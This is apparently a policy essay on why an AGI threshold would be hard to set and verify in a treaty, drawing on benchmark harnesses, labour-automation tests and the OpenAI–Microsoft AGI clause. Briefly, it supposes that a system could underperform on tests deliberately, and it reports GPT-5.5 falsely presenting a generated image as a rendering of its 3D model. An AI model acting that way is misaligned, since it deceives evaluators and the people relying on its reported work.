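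On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent with its standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, called the Provider Adapter (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. The standard one works the same way for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when it gets long.

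The adapter mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights a run in which Astra scored 96.7 per cent using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. Effort also affected the score, but irregularly. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent at no effort and 17.5 per cent at low effort. Depending on the settings, the same model scored between 17.5 and 99.9 per cent.

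Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the harness discarded the private reasoning of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

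They also estimated that the average human tester had scored 48 per cent on those games. ARC Prize usually says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments. Both figures can be right, since the first describes an average person's efficiency and the second what people are able to solve, but a treaty that set the line at "human level on ARC-AGI-3" could mean either.

ARC Prize and OpenAI both have good reasons for their choice of harness. ARC Prize wants to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. OpenAI wants the test to match the way people use its products. ARC Prize now reports both results.

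Suppose a treaty had set the threshold at 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September, Astra would have been legal by one result and illegal by the other, though both came from the same independent tester. To avoid this, the drafters would have had to specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the budget, the set of games and the version of the model, as well as the score.

Naming the harness also creates a problem. If the treaty had named the standard one, it would have allowed a system that scores below the threshold on that harness but can do far better in ordinary use. If it had allowed any harness, a system could cross the threshold without any change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's makers almost tripled its score by changing two settings. A government could therefore breach the treaty because somebody had written better software for a model the government had built the year before.

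Budgets cause a similar problem, because spending more usually improves the result by letting the system think longer, try again or check its work. But Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, while its best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000. A spending cap would mean little unless the treaty also specified what the money could be spent on.

### How long a hard test stays hard

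*Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 26 March 2026) reported that the leading models all scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The test's designers knew of no other general test of AI agents that models had yet to master. A little over five months later, Astra scored above 50 per cent on both harnesses. A negotiator in March might have thought that a treaty limit of 50 per cent left plenty of room.

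FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only slightly longer. It is the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98 per cent, and Epoch declared the set exhausted.

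The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If a treaty had cited the original version, its parties would have had to choose between continuing to use problems they knew were faulty and reopening the treaty text.

Some of this progress may come from developers optimizing for the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles can lose its value as training data grows to cover it, which is one reason the designers moved to interactive games. Even so, the new test did not stay out of reach for long. Treaties between rivals usually take years to negotiate, so any test they chose at the start would probably be out of date by the time they signed.

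A top score does not show that a system is AGI either. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that mastering it would not prove that a system was AGI, and it is already considering what the next test should measure.

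Researchers are right to replace a test that no longer separates strong systems from stronger ones. Governments would find it harder to replace a test used in a treaty, because each new test would change the treaty's threshold. The country with the most advanced system would have to agree to the change, and it might prefer a test that its system had not yet passed.

### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's charter suggests a different kind of measure, based on work that people pay for. Profit alone is not enough because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once equated AGI with $100 billion in profit. A better test would give an AI real jobs and compare its work with a professional's.

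*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind, built at OpenAI. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience in those occupations based the tasks on their own work. The team released 220 of the tasks and an automated grader. In October 2025, they found that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of industry experts.

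In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result. The test uses paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and web apps. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best system met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

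Much of the gap comes from the choice of work. According to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), the median public task in GDPval takes an expert 2.34 hours and comes with one reference file. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Many of them involve software that AI systems still operate badly. In October 2025, a government wanting to show that AI was close to human level at paid work could have cited GDPval, and a rival could have cited the Remote Labor Index to dispute this.

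Both tests also cover a small part of the economy. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks to GDPval, with a median length of four hours, and brings the number of occupations covered to 80. The US government's classification has more than 800. *Joules-to-GDP* also notes that its new tasks were not chosen in proportion to each occupation's share of the economy, so a score on them is not an estimate of how much work AI can do.

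Scores on both tests have kept rising. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports an Elo rating of 1,861 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a version of GDPval. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, is based on how often one competitor beats another. It can show that Opus 5 is better than Fable 5, but a treaty would need a measure of how both compare with people.

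The Center for AI Safety gave each system up to 24 hours per project and a budget of usually $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which is more expensive to run. It also added a second AI to criticise the first one's work, which improved the results. These were sensible choices for researchers who want to see what a system can do, but the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate each of them.

Grading is also a problem. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the humans about four older systems. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the human judges' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had falsely presented a generated picture as a rendering of its 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software, which AI systems still do poorly. The AI judge ranked the systems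 in roughly the right order, but its score would have wrongly put GPT-5.5 above a treaty threshold of 10 per cent.

### Why economic statistics lag behind

Governments could measure AI's effect on the economy instead of using tests. Output and employment figures already exist, they do not depend on a test harness, and a government would find it hard to hide the loss of half its office jobs. A treaty might set the AGI threshold at the point when machines do a given share of the work that people did in 2020.

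So far, the economic figures have moved much less than the test scores. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports falling employment among early-career American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers and less exposed occupations show no such decline, and the overall effect on employment is small. Meanwhile, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year.

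When jobs disappear, somebody still has to decide whether AI was the cause. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that American companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That count misses cuts that companies made because of AI without saying so. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI because that looked better than admitting to poor sales.

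Price is one of several causes of the delay between what a system can do and what the statistics show. If Fable 5 used its whole $150 budget on each freelance project and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of them, each success would cost about $950. The average project is worth $600, and the client would still have to pay someone to pick out the good results. A system may therefore be able to do a job but cost too much to use. Because wages vary, the same system could also replace translators in Zurich but not in Hanoi.

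Law has a similar effect. If only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription, an AI that prescribes as well as a doctor will not reduce the number of doctors by much. Even where the law allows AI to do the work, firms adapt slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

A state could therefore keep its statistics below the line by not deploying its best system. A government might have a system that could do most office jobs but let only 500 scientists in a weapons laboratory use it. No clerk would lose a job, no company would report a profit from it, and national output would look the same as before. By an economic measure, that government would not have AGI, although it may have exactly the system its rival feared. Another country could cross the same line by letting every firm use a much weaker system.

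GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid this problem because a tester can run them on a system that has never been on sale, though the tester would need access to the system.

### Who runs the test?

Almost everything known about AI test scores comes from companies that want high ones. These companies willingly let outsiders test their models, and they complain when a result seems too low. OpenAI's engineers investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3 because the results embarrassed them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore worry that companies will inflate their scores by training models on questions very similar to those in a test, and they advise graders to reword the questions.

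Under a treaty that banned AGI, a government would want its systems to score low, and it could get low scores without lying. For example, a laboratory that ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the official harness could have reported 13.3 per cent, and its engineers would have had no reason to find out why the figure was so low. A system might also underperform on purpose, and outsiders could find it very hard to tell this from a real lack of ability.

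If the other side ran the test instead, it would want the opposite result. Its testers would use the best harness they could build and the largest budget they could get. If they reported 99.9 per cent and the owner reported 62.7, both could show how they got their scores.

The testers would also need close access to the system, and its owner would fear that they might copy it or learn how it was built. Vaynman and Volpe see this difficulty in inspecting AI generally. The owner could keep the system on its own computers and let the testers send it questions, but the testers would then have to trust that the answers came from the right system.

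A neutral body like ARC Prize might do better, and its work on Astra is probably the closest existing example. But the company still controlled part of what ARC Prize could see. ARC Prize notes that it cannot see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves between requests. That is tolerable when a company is trying to show how good its model is, but an inspector checking whether a government is hiding something would want to see the reasoning.

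The neutral body would also have to keep its questions secret so that nobody could prepare for them. But a government that failed a secret test would have no way to check that the test was fair. The questions would also be hard to keep secret after the first use, because the system being tested has to read them.

All these arrangements assume that the tester knows which system to test. Hendrycks and colleagues can let anyone grade a model because they have publicly available models in mind. Outsiders knew about OpenAI's stronger internal model only because the company chose to announce its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. A government that had promised not to build AGI would have good reason to hide such a model, and it could give inspectors unlimited access to an older one instead.

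## What happened when a contract depended on AGI?

OpenAI and Microsoft have already tried using AGI as a legal threshold. From 2019 until 2026, their contract made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. No other known agreement has made so much depend on that question. The companies revised the terms more than once, argued over them, and then dropped them.

### The original terms

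Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July announcement, in which it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The licence would not cover AGI, so a nonprofit founded to make AGI benefit everyone could take Microsoft's money without promising AGI in return.

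The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page text defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses almost the same definition, but with "systems" in the plural. Under the charter, a collection of specialised programs might qualify if together they outperformed humans at most such work, whereas the contract's wording suggests that a single system had to do so.

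OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide whether the company had reached AGI, according to Musk's first complaint (Musk (2024), in *Complaint*). Fortune (2025) also reports that OpenAI alone could decide. If the board decided that it had, Microsoft would have no claim to OpenAI's most valuable technology, so the contract gave the decision to OpenAI, the side that stood to gain.

Accounts differ on why Microsoft agreed to this. The Information reports that its executives had few reservations in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft signed anyway because it was so far behind in AI. The two accounts may describe different executives. A government could likewise accept a vague treaty because the threshold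 seemed remote or because it badly wanted the rest of the deal.

### The $100 billion test

The companies revised the agreement in 2023 and did not publish the new terms. Those terms are known only from press reports, which do not entirely agree.

In December 2024 The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI had capped the profits of its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to the passage Willison quotes, the 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate those maximum profits, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the figure as an addition to the old definition, so a system would have to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and be able to generate that profit.

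A press report, *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (June 2025), instead describes two levels of AGI. In this account, OpenAI's board could declare the first on its own judgement, with no profit test. OpenAI could declare the second, called "sufficient AGI", when its systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft the profits it was owed. Microsoft had to approve this second declaration, after which OpenAI would gain the right to sell or license all its technology through other cloud providers.

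The reports also conflict over what Microsoft would lose. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that OpenAI could limit Microsoft's access to future technology once OpenAI reached AGI. But one of The Information's sources said Microsoft would receive everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The trial exhibit cannot resolve this because it is the 2019 contract.

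The $100 billion figure was a sensible test for Microsoft, even though it had little to do with intelligence. OpenAI would have to be able to pay the full return before cutting Microsoft off, so Microsoft would not lose its investment to an early declaration of AGI.

The profit test was also less precise than it looks. The reported wording required the ability to generate the profits, and a system can have that ability before it has earned anything. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the parties would have had to rely on a forecast. If OpenAI's accountants predicted that a new system would earn $12 billion a year for ten years, and Microsoft's predicted $7 billion, OpenAI would say the system had passed with $120 billion and Microsoft would say it had failed with $70 billion. The two sides might agree about what the system could do and disagree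 only about future prices and competitors.

### The threat to declare

By 2025 OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, according to Slashdot's summary, and OpenAI and Microsoft were in bitter negotiations, partly because they could not agree on what the term meant. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

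Futurism reports that OpenAI's executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Under the 2019 definition, this would have been a bold claim, since programming is only one kind of valuable work. OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that much of the economy runs on software, and that a system able to write any program could soon do many other jobs. Microsoft could have sued, but the case would have been long because neither company had defined AGI precisely.

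OpenAI never declared that it had achieved AGI. It may have doubted that its systems qualified, or feared the lawsuit. The power to declare still helped it in negotiations, because Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature announcement and so had a reason to bargain before one came.

### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) did not say who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them, what test they would use or how many had to agree.

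The new terms also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so it no longer risked losing the technology inside its own products. Its rights would still stop being exclusive when AGI arrived, and it would no longer be the only cloud provider through which outside developers could connect their software to OpenAI's models. Once the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI would also stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue and stop sharing its confidential research methods, although Microsoft's right to those methods was due to expire in 2030 anyway.

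That last change alone gave both sides a strong interest in the panel's answer. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts OpenAI's payments at 20 per cent of revenue, so a "yes" from the panel would have saved OpenAI $2 billion for every $10 billion it earned.

OpenAI probably accepted the panel because it needed Microsoft's approval to turn its business into a for-profit corporation. It stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't complete the change by the end of the year. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* treats the panel as one of several concessions Microsoft won in return for its approval. Neither company said that this was the reason.

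The panel was a safeguard against a false declaration of AGI. Under the announced terms, it would verify a declaration after OpenAI had made one, and there was no sign that Microsoft or the experts could start the process themselves. This suited the contract because OpenAI was the party with a reason to declare AGI. OpenAI made no declaration, so nobody found out whether a group of experts could have agreed.

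In February 2026 Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI to reassure people that OpenAI's new deal with Amazon had not changed their own. The two companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it "remains the same", but they did not repeat the definition. Two months later they rewrote the agreement again.

### The end of the clause

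Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but are capped at a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue from the partnership.

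OpenAI's (2026) announcement, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, does not contain the word AGI, so commentators had to infer from its phrase about technology progress that the clause was gone. Ars Technica called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause, and Willison wrote that, as far as he could tell, the clause was dead. Foley (2026) drew the same conclusion with less hesitation in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

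| Version | What AGI would trigger | Definition | Who decided | Who gained from a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract, 2019 | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI | One highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | OpenAI |
| 2023 terms, according to press reports | Limits on Microsoft's access to new technology (disputed), and for "sufficient AGI" the right to sell everything through other cloud providers | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, either for AGI itself or only for "sufficient AGI" | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval needed for "sufficient AGI" | OpenAI |
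| Agreement of October 2025 | End of Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue | Not published | OpenAI declares, then an expert panel verifies | OpenAI |
| Amendment of April 2026 | Nothing that the companies have announced | None needed | Nobody | Nobody |

The companies gave general reasons, saying they wanted to simplify the partnership and citing flexibility, certainty and greater predictability. A payment that an unnamed panel could stop at any moment would presumably have made planning difficult. But the companies did not say that the definition of AGI had caused trouble, or that they had ever tried and failed to apply it.

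Reporters and analysts mostly attribute the amendment to commercial causes. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites The Information's report that the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach its exclusive rights. Altman and Nadella reportedly settled the matter in person over several weeks. Foley quotes two analysts at Directions on Microsoft, which advises Microsoft's customers. Wes Miller thought the amendment would help with regulators worried about customers becoming locked in to Microsoft. David Berry noted that Microsoft was relying less on OpenAI and working more with Anthropic, while customers increasingly wanted models from several suppliers.

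If these accounts are right, the companies reopened the contract because of a dispute over cloud computing, and dropped the AGI clause along with much else. Its removal is therefore only modest evidence that vagueness makes an agreement unworkable. The 2025 quarrel is better evidence because, according to reports from that year, the companies were fighting partly over the meaning of AGI.

In September 2026, at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra where he announced the "AGI era", OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", Axios reported. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Because no payment depended on it, he could also say that he personally thought AGI had arrived, a remark that would have worried Microsoft a year earlier.

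### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, came closest to getting a court to rule on whether a particular model was AGI. In a complaint filed in a California state court in February 2024, he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a model he believed OpenAI was developing.

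Musk cited exam results as evidence that GPT-4 was AGI. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate students, and 77 per cent on an exam for sommeliers. He also quoted the Microsoft researchers who had called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. This evidence fits the definition of AGI he gave elsewhere in the complaint, a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human". It is much weaker under the contract's definition, because the bar exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's work and law is a small part of the economy.

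In counterclaims filed in federal court in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) also used a loose definition of AGI, describing it as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This description doesn't mention autonomy or economically valuable work, and it doesn't specify which tasks the system must do better than humans, so a chess program could meet it.

Musk also objected to the board that would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after which most of its members left. Musk alleged that Altman had picked the new members with Microsoft's blessing, and that they were "ill equipped by design" to judge this. If he was right, Microsoft had gained influence over a decision from which the contract had excluded it. No court ruled on the allegation, but it illustrates how much the choice of decision-maker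 matters when the definition allows either answer.

The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a decision about AGI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day (*Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, OPB, 2026). By then the claims before the jury concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity and whether its founders had enriched themselves unfairly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach.

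More than two years had passed since Musk asked for a ruling on GPT-4, and OpenAI had already released much stronger models. Even a clear ruling would have come too late to be much help to anyone deciding whether to build the next model.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have been a second case. On 25 February 2026, The Information reported that Amazon planned to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion paid at the start and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. Reuters relayed the story in *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* but could not verify it, and the companies were still negotiating.

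The final terms confirm half of this. GeekWire examined the documents Amazon filed with the US financial regulator when it announced the deal two days later. Amazon can buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, but it must buy them if OpenAI lists on a stock market or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the public version of the document omits the definition of that term. The obligation expires at the end of 2028.

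Some journalists suspected that the hidden "Mandatory Funding Event" in the reported Amazon deal was AGI. GeekWire interpreted Altman as denying this when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Read literally, his answer rules out new deals like Microsoft's, which had rights that would end at AGI, but not a deal in which reaching AGI would trigger a payment, as the journalists suspected of Amazon's. The event could be a sales target or something else, and no public evidence shows that it is AGI.

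### From companies to states

OpenAI and Microsoft had advantages that rival governments would lack. They could take a dispute to court and expect the loser to obey. They wrote their contract in one language. After October 2025 Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it profited when OpenAI did well, and its licence gave it a close view of OpenAI's models. Even so, they never found a way of deciding whether AGI had been reached that both were willing to keep. They first left the judgement to OpenAI, reportedly added a profit figure and a right of approval for Microsoft, and then brought in outside experts.

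The clause lasted almost seven years without a lawsuit between Microsoft and OpenAI, which could be grounds for hope about a treaty. Its vagueness did little harm while AGI seemed far away. When AGI seemed closer, the companies renegotiated, and each could offer the other something unrelated to AGI, as when Microsoft approved OpenAI's restructuring. The United States and China also have plenty to offer each other, but a government that thought it was about to gain a decisive lead would demand very large concessions before accepting a stricter definition.

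The clause was also easy to replace because it was about money. Microsoft wanted to know how long it would have the technology and how much OpenAI would pay. The companies could settle both without mentioning AGI, by writing in the years 2030 and 2032 and a maximum payment. Two governments that feared a dangerous system could agree to wait until 2032, but they could not tell from the date how dangerous the system would be by then.

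OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI, so Microsoft worried that it would do so too early. A treaty would also reverse this incentive, because a state that had promised not to build AGI would gain by denying that it had built it. If the treaty relied on a panel like the one of October 2025, which could act only after the builder declared AGI, the state could keep the panel from ever meeting by staying silent.

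One part of the contract does resemble a treaty limit. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* reports that the contract, which ran through 2030, barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own. The ban applied only to Microsoft, but it gave the company the same incentives as a state under a ban. Microsoft was building AI models, and if one had come close to AGI, the company would have had a strong incentive to deny that it was AGI.

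The companies replaced that restraint in October 2025. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies did not publish the limits, saying only that they were far larger than the systems then used to train leading models. They did not explain the change either, and Microsoft may simply have bargained for more freedom. But they based the new restraint on computing power, which both companies could measure.

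## Would each side be able to declare the line uncrossed?

Under a treaty against AGI, a government with a borderline system would want to deny that the system was AGI. The argument that this would wreck the treaty has four steps.

1. Several respectable definitions of AGI exist, and they give different answers about systems in the disputed range.
2. A government whose system falls in that range picks a definition that the system fails.
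3. Its rival cannot prove that it picked the definition in bad faith.
4. Without proof the rival does not respond, so the limit fails.

Suppose the United States and China had signed such a treaty in 2025 without defining AGI, and an American company had then released GPT-6 Astra. China could have cited the commentary in *Nature* to call Astra AGI, and the United States could have denied it by applying Demis Hassabis's stricter standard.

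Bad faith is hard to prove because the same strict definition appeals to both honest sceptics and cheats. China would have a stronger case that the United States was acting in bad faith if Washington had endorsed a looser definition before an American system met it, or if Chinese spies found a memo comparing how convenient each definition would be. Bad faith would be much harder to prove against a government that had never committed to a definition.

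Aguilera Briones wants countries to have public institutions that can contest, certify and revise the definitions of AGI they import. That may be good advice for a country that buys its AI from foreign companies, but if both parties to a treaty followed it, each could have an official body certify that its own system was not AGI.

The last step is the weakest. A government can retaliate on strong suspicion, without the kind of proof a court needs. But without that proof, allies would be slower to join in sanctions, and the accused could present any retaliation as aggression. The builder of the system should therefore still expect a response, though a weaker one.

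### Accusing a rival that has kept its word

A government that wants to leave the treaty can also exploit the disputed range by adopting a definition of AGI that its rival's best system meets. It can then accuse the rival of building AGI and resume its own work, claiming to be the injured party. The rival cannot prove this accusation is dishonest either.

The accuser may not even need a double standard. AI systems have uneven abilities, so one definition can separate two systems of roughly equal power. Suppose an American system could do most office work, while a Chinese one was worse at office work but could also run factory and warehouse machines. A definition limited to non-physical tasks, like Google DeepMind's, might cover only the American system, while one that counted all paid work, like the one in OpenAI's charter, might cover only the Chinese system. Each government could then apply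 its preferred definition to both systems and find only the other government in breach.

This also makes the treaty less attractive to a government that intends to comply, since it could give up the benefits of more advanced AI and still be accused of a violation.

### How much vagueness could an agreement survive?

A simple repeated game gives a rough idea. The numbers in it are invented and serve only as an illustration.

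In each period, two governments choose whether to hold back or cross the line. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A government that crosses alone gets 5 in that period. With probability q, both sides recognise the crossing, restraint ends for good, and each gets 1 in every later period. Otherwise the game continues as before. Each government values a payoff in the next period at a fraction d of the same payoff now.

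A government that crosses gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. If both sides recognise the crossing, it loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later period. Those losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d), and they occur with probability q. The government therefore has reason to hold back if q × 2d/(1 − d) is at least 2, which is the same as:

dq/(1 − d) ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1

With d = 0.8, d/(1 − d) is 4, so q must be at least 0.25. A government that plans to keep crossing the line until caught faces the same condition, because it makes the same choice in each period.

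Restraint can hold even when q, the chance that a crossing is both noticed and agreed to be one, is low. Suppose each side has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a crossing. If the two would then agree 90 per cent of the time that it was a crossing, q is 0.81 and restraint holds easily. If they would agree only 30 per cent of the time, q falls to 0.27 and restraint still just holds, because the punishment is long enough to make up for the low chance of receiving it.

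False accusations make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose restraint has a 5 per cent chance of ending in any period when nobody has crossed, and let q now be the total chance that it ends in a period when somebody has. Collapse is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to each side. If V is the value of continued restraint, then V = 3 + 0.8 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 5), which makes V about 13.3, down from 15 without false accusations. Crossing still gains the government 2, but it raises the chance of dropping from 13.3 to 5 by only q − 0.05. The government has reason to hold back if 0.8 × (q − 0.05) × 8.33 is at least 2, so q must now be at least 0.35, and 0.27 is no longer enough.

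Each percentage point of false accusations raises the required q by two points. One point is needed because a crossing has to stand out against the false alarms, and the other because restraint is worth less when a false accusation may end it anyway. A vague line makes real crossings harder to establish and false ones easier to allege.

The model's most serious omission is the lasting advantage a crossing might bring. In the version without false accusations, if the crosser's head start left it with 2 per period after the collapse instead of 1, q would have to be at least 0.5 to deter a crossing. If the head start left it with 2.5, recognition would have to be certain, and above 2.5 even certain recognition would not be enough. People who fear AGI often expect such an advantage from a system that designs its own successors. If they are right, a rival's response after the crossing would come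 too late.

Governments may also give the future less weight as AGI seems to get closer. A government that expects the contest to be decided soon has a low d, and at d = 0.5 only the certainty of recognition would hold it back. More hopefully, the model also leaves out governments' ability to repair an agreement after a quarrel and to punish a small breach with something milder than permanent collapse.

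### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Nobody has run this game with governments, but in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how groups of students behave when they don't know where a dangerous threshold lies. They didn't tell the players that the experiment was about climate change. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid all ten players 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

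When the players knew the threshold, eight groups out of ten reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had contributed far less than promised. When the players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached it.

In ten other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the number after everyone had contributed. Nine of them gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance. Ten more groups didn't know the threshold or the size of the loss, and only three of them had any chance, at most 20 per cent. For all four groups that had a chance, the wheel chose a threshold higher than their contributions. Of the 20 groups with a known threshold, 18 avoided the loss, while none of the 20 with an unknown threshold did.

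Players who did not know the threshold sounded more cautious, proposing on average that their group contribute 166 chips, compared with 152 when the threshold was known and the loss was fixed. But their groups then contributed an average of only 77 chips, compared with 151.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reported results for narrower ranges, with ten groups of ten for each.

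| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10, and the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The group results in the first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so they are not a replication.

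Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sudden collapse between the second and third rows. If a player knows that the group needs 150 chips and will otherwise have 149, one more chip saves that player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents, and every chip also pays 5 cents, but a chip costs €1. The chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. That limit falls between the ranges of 10 and 20 in the table.

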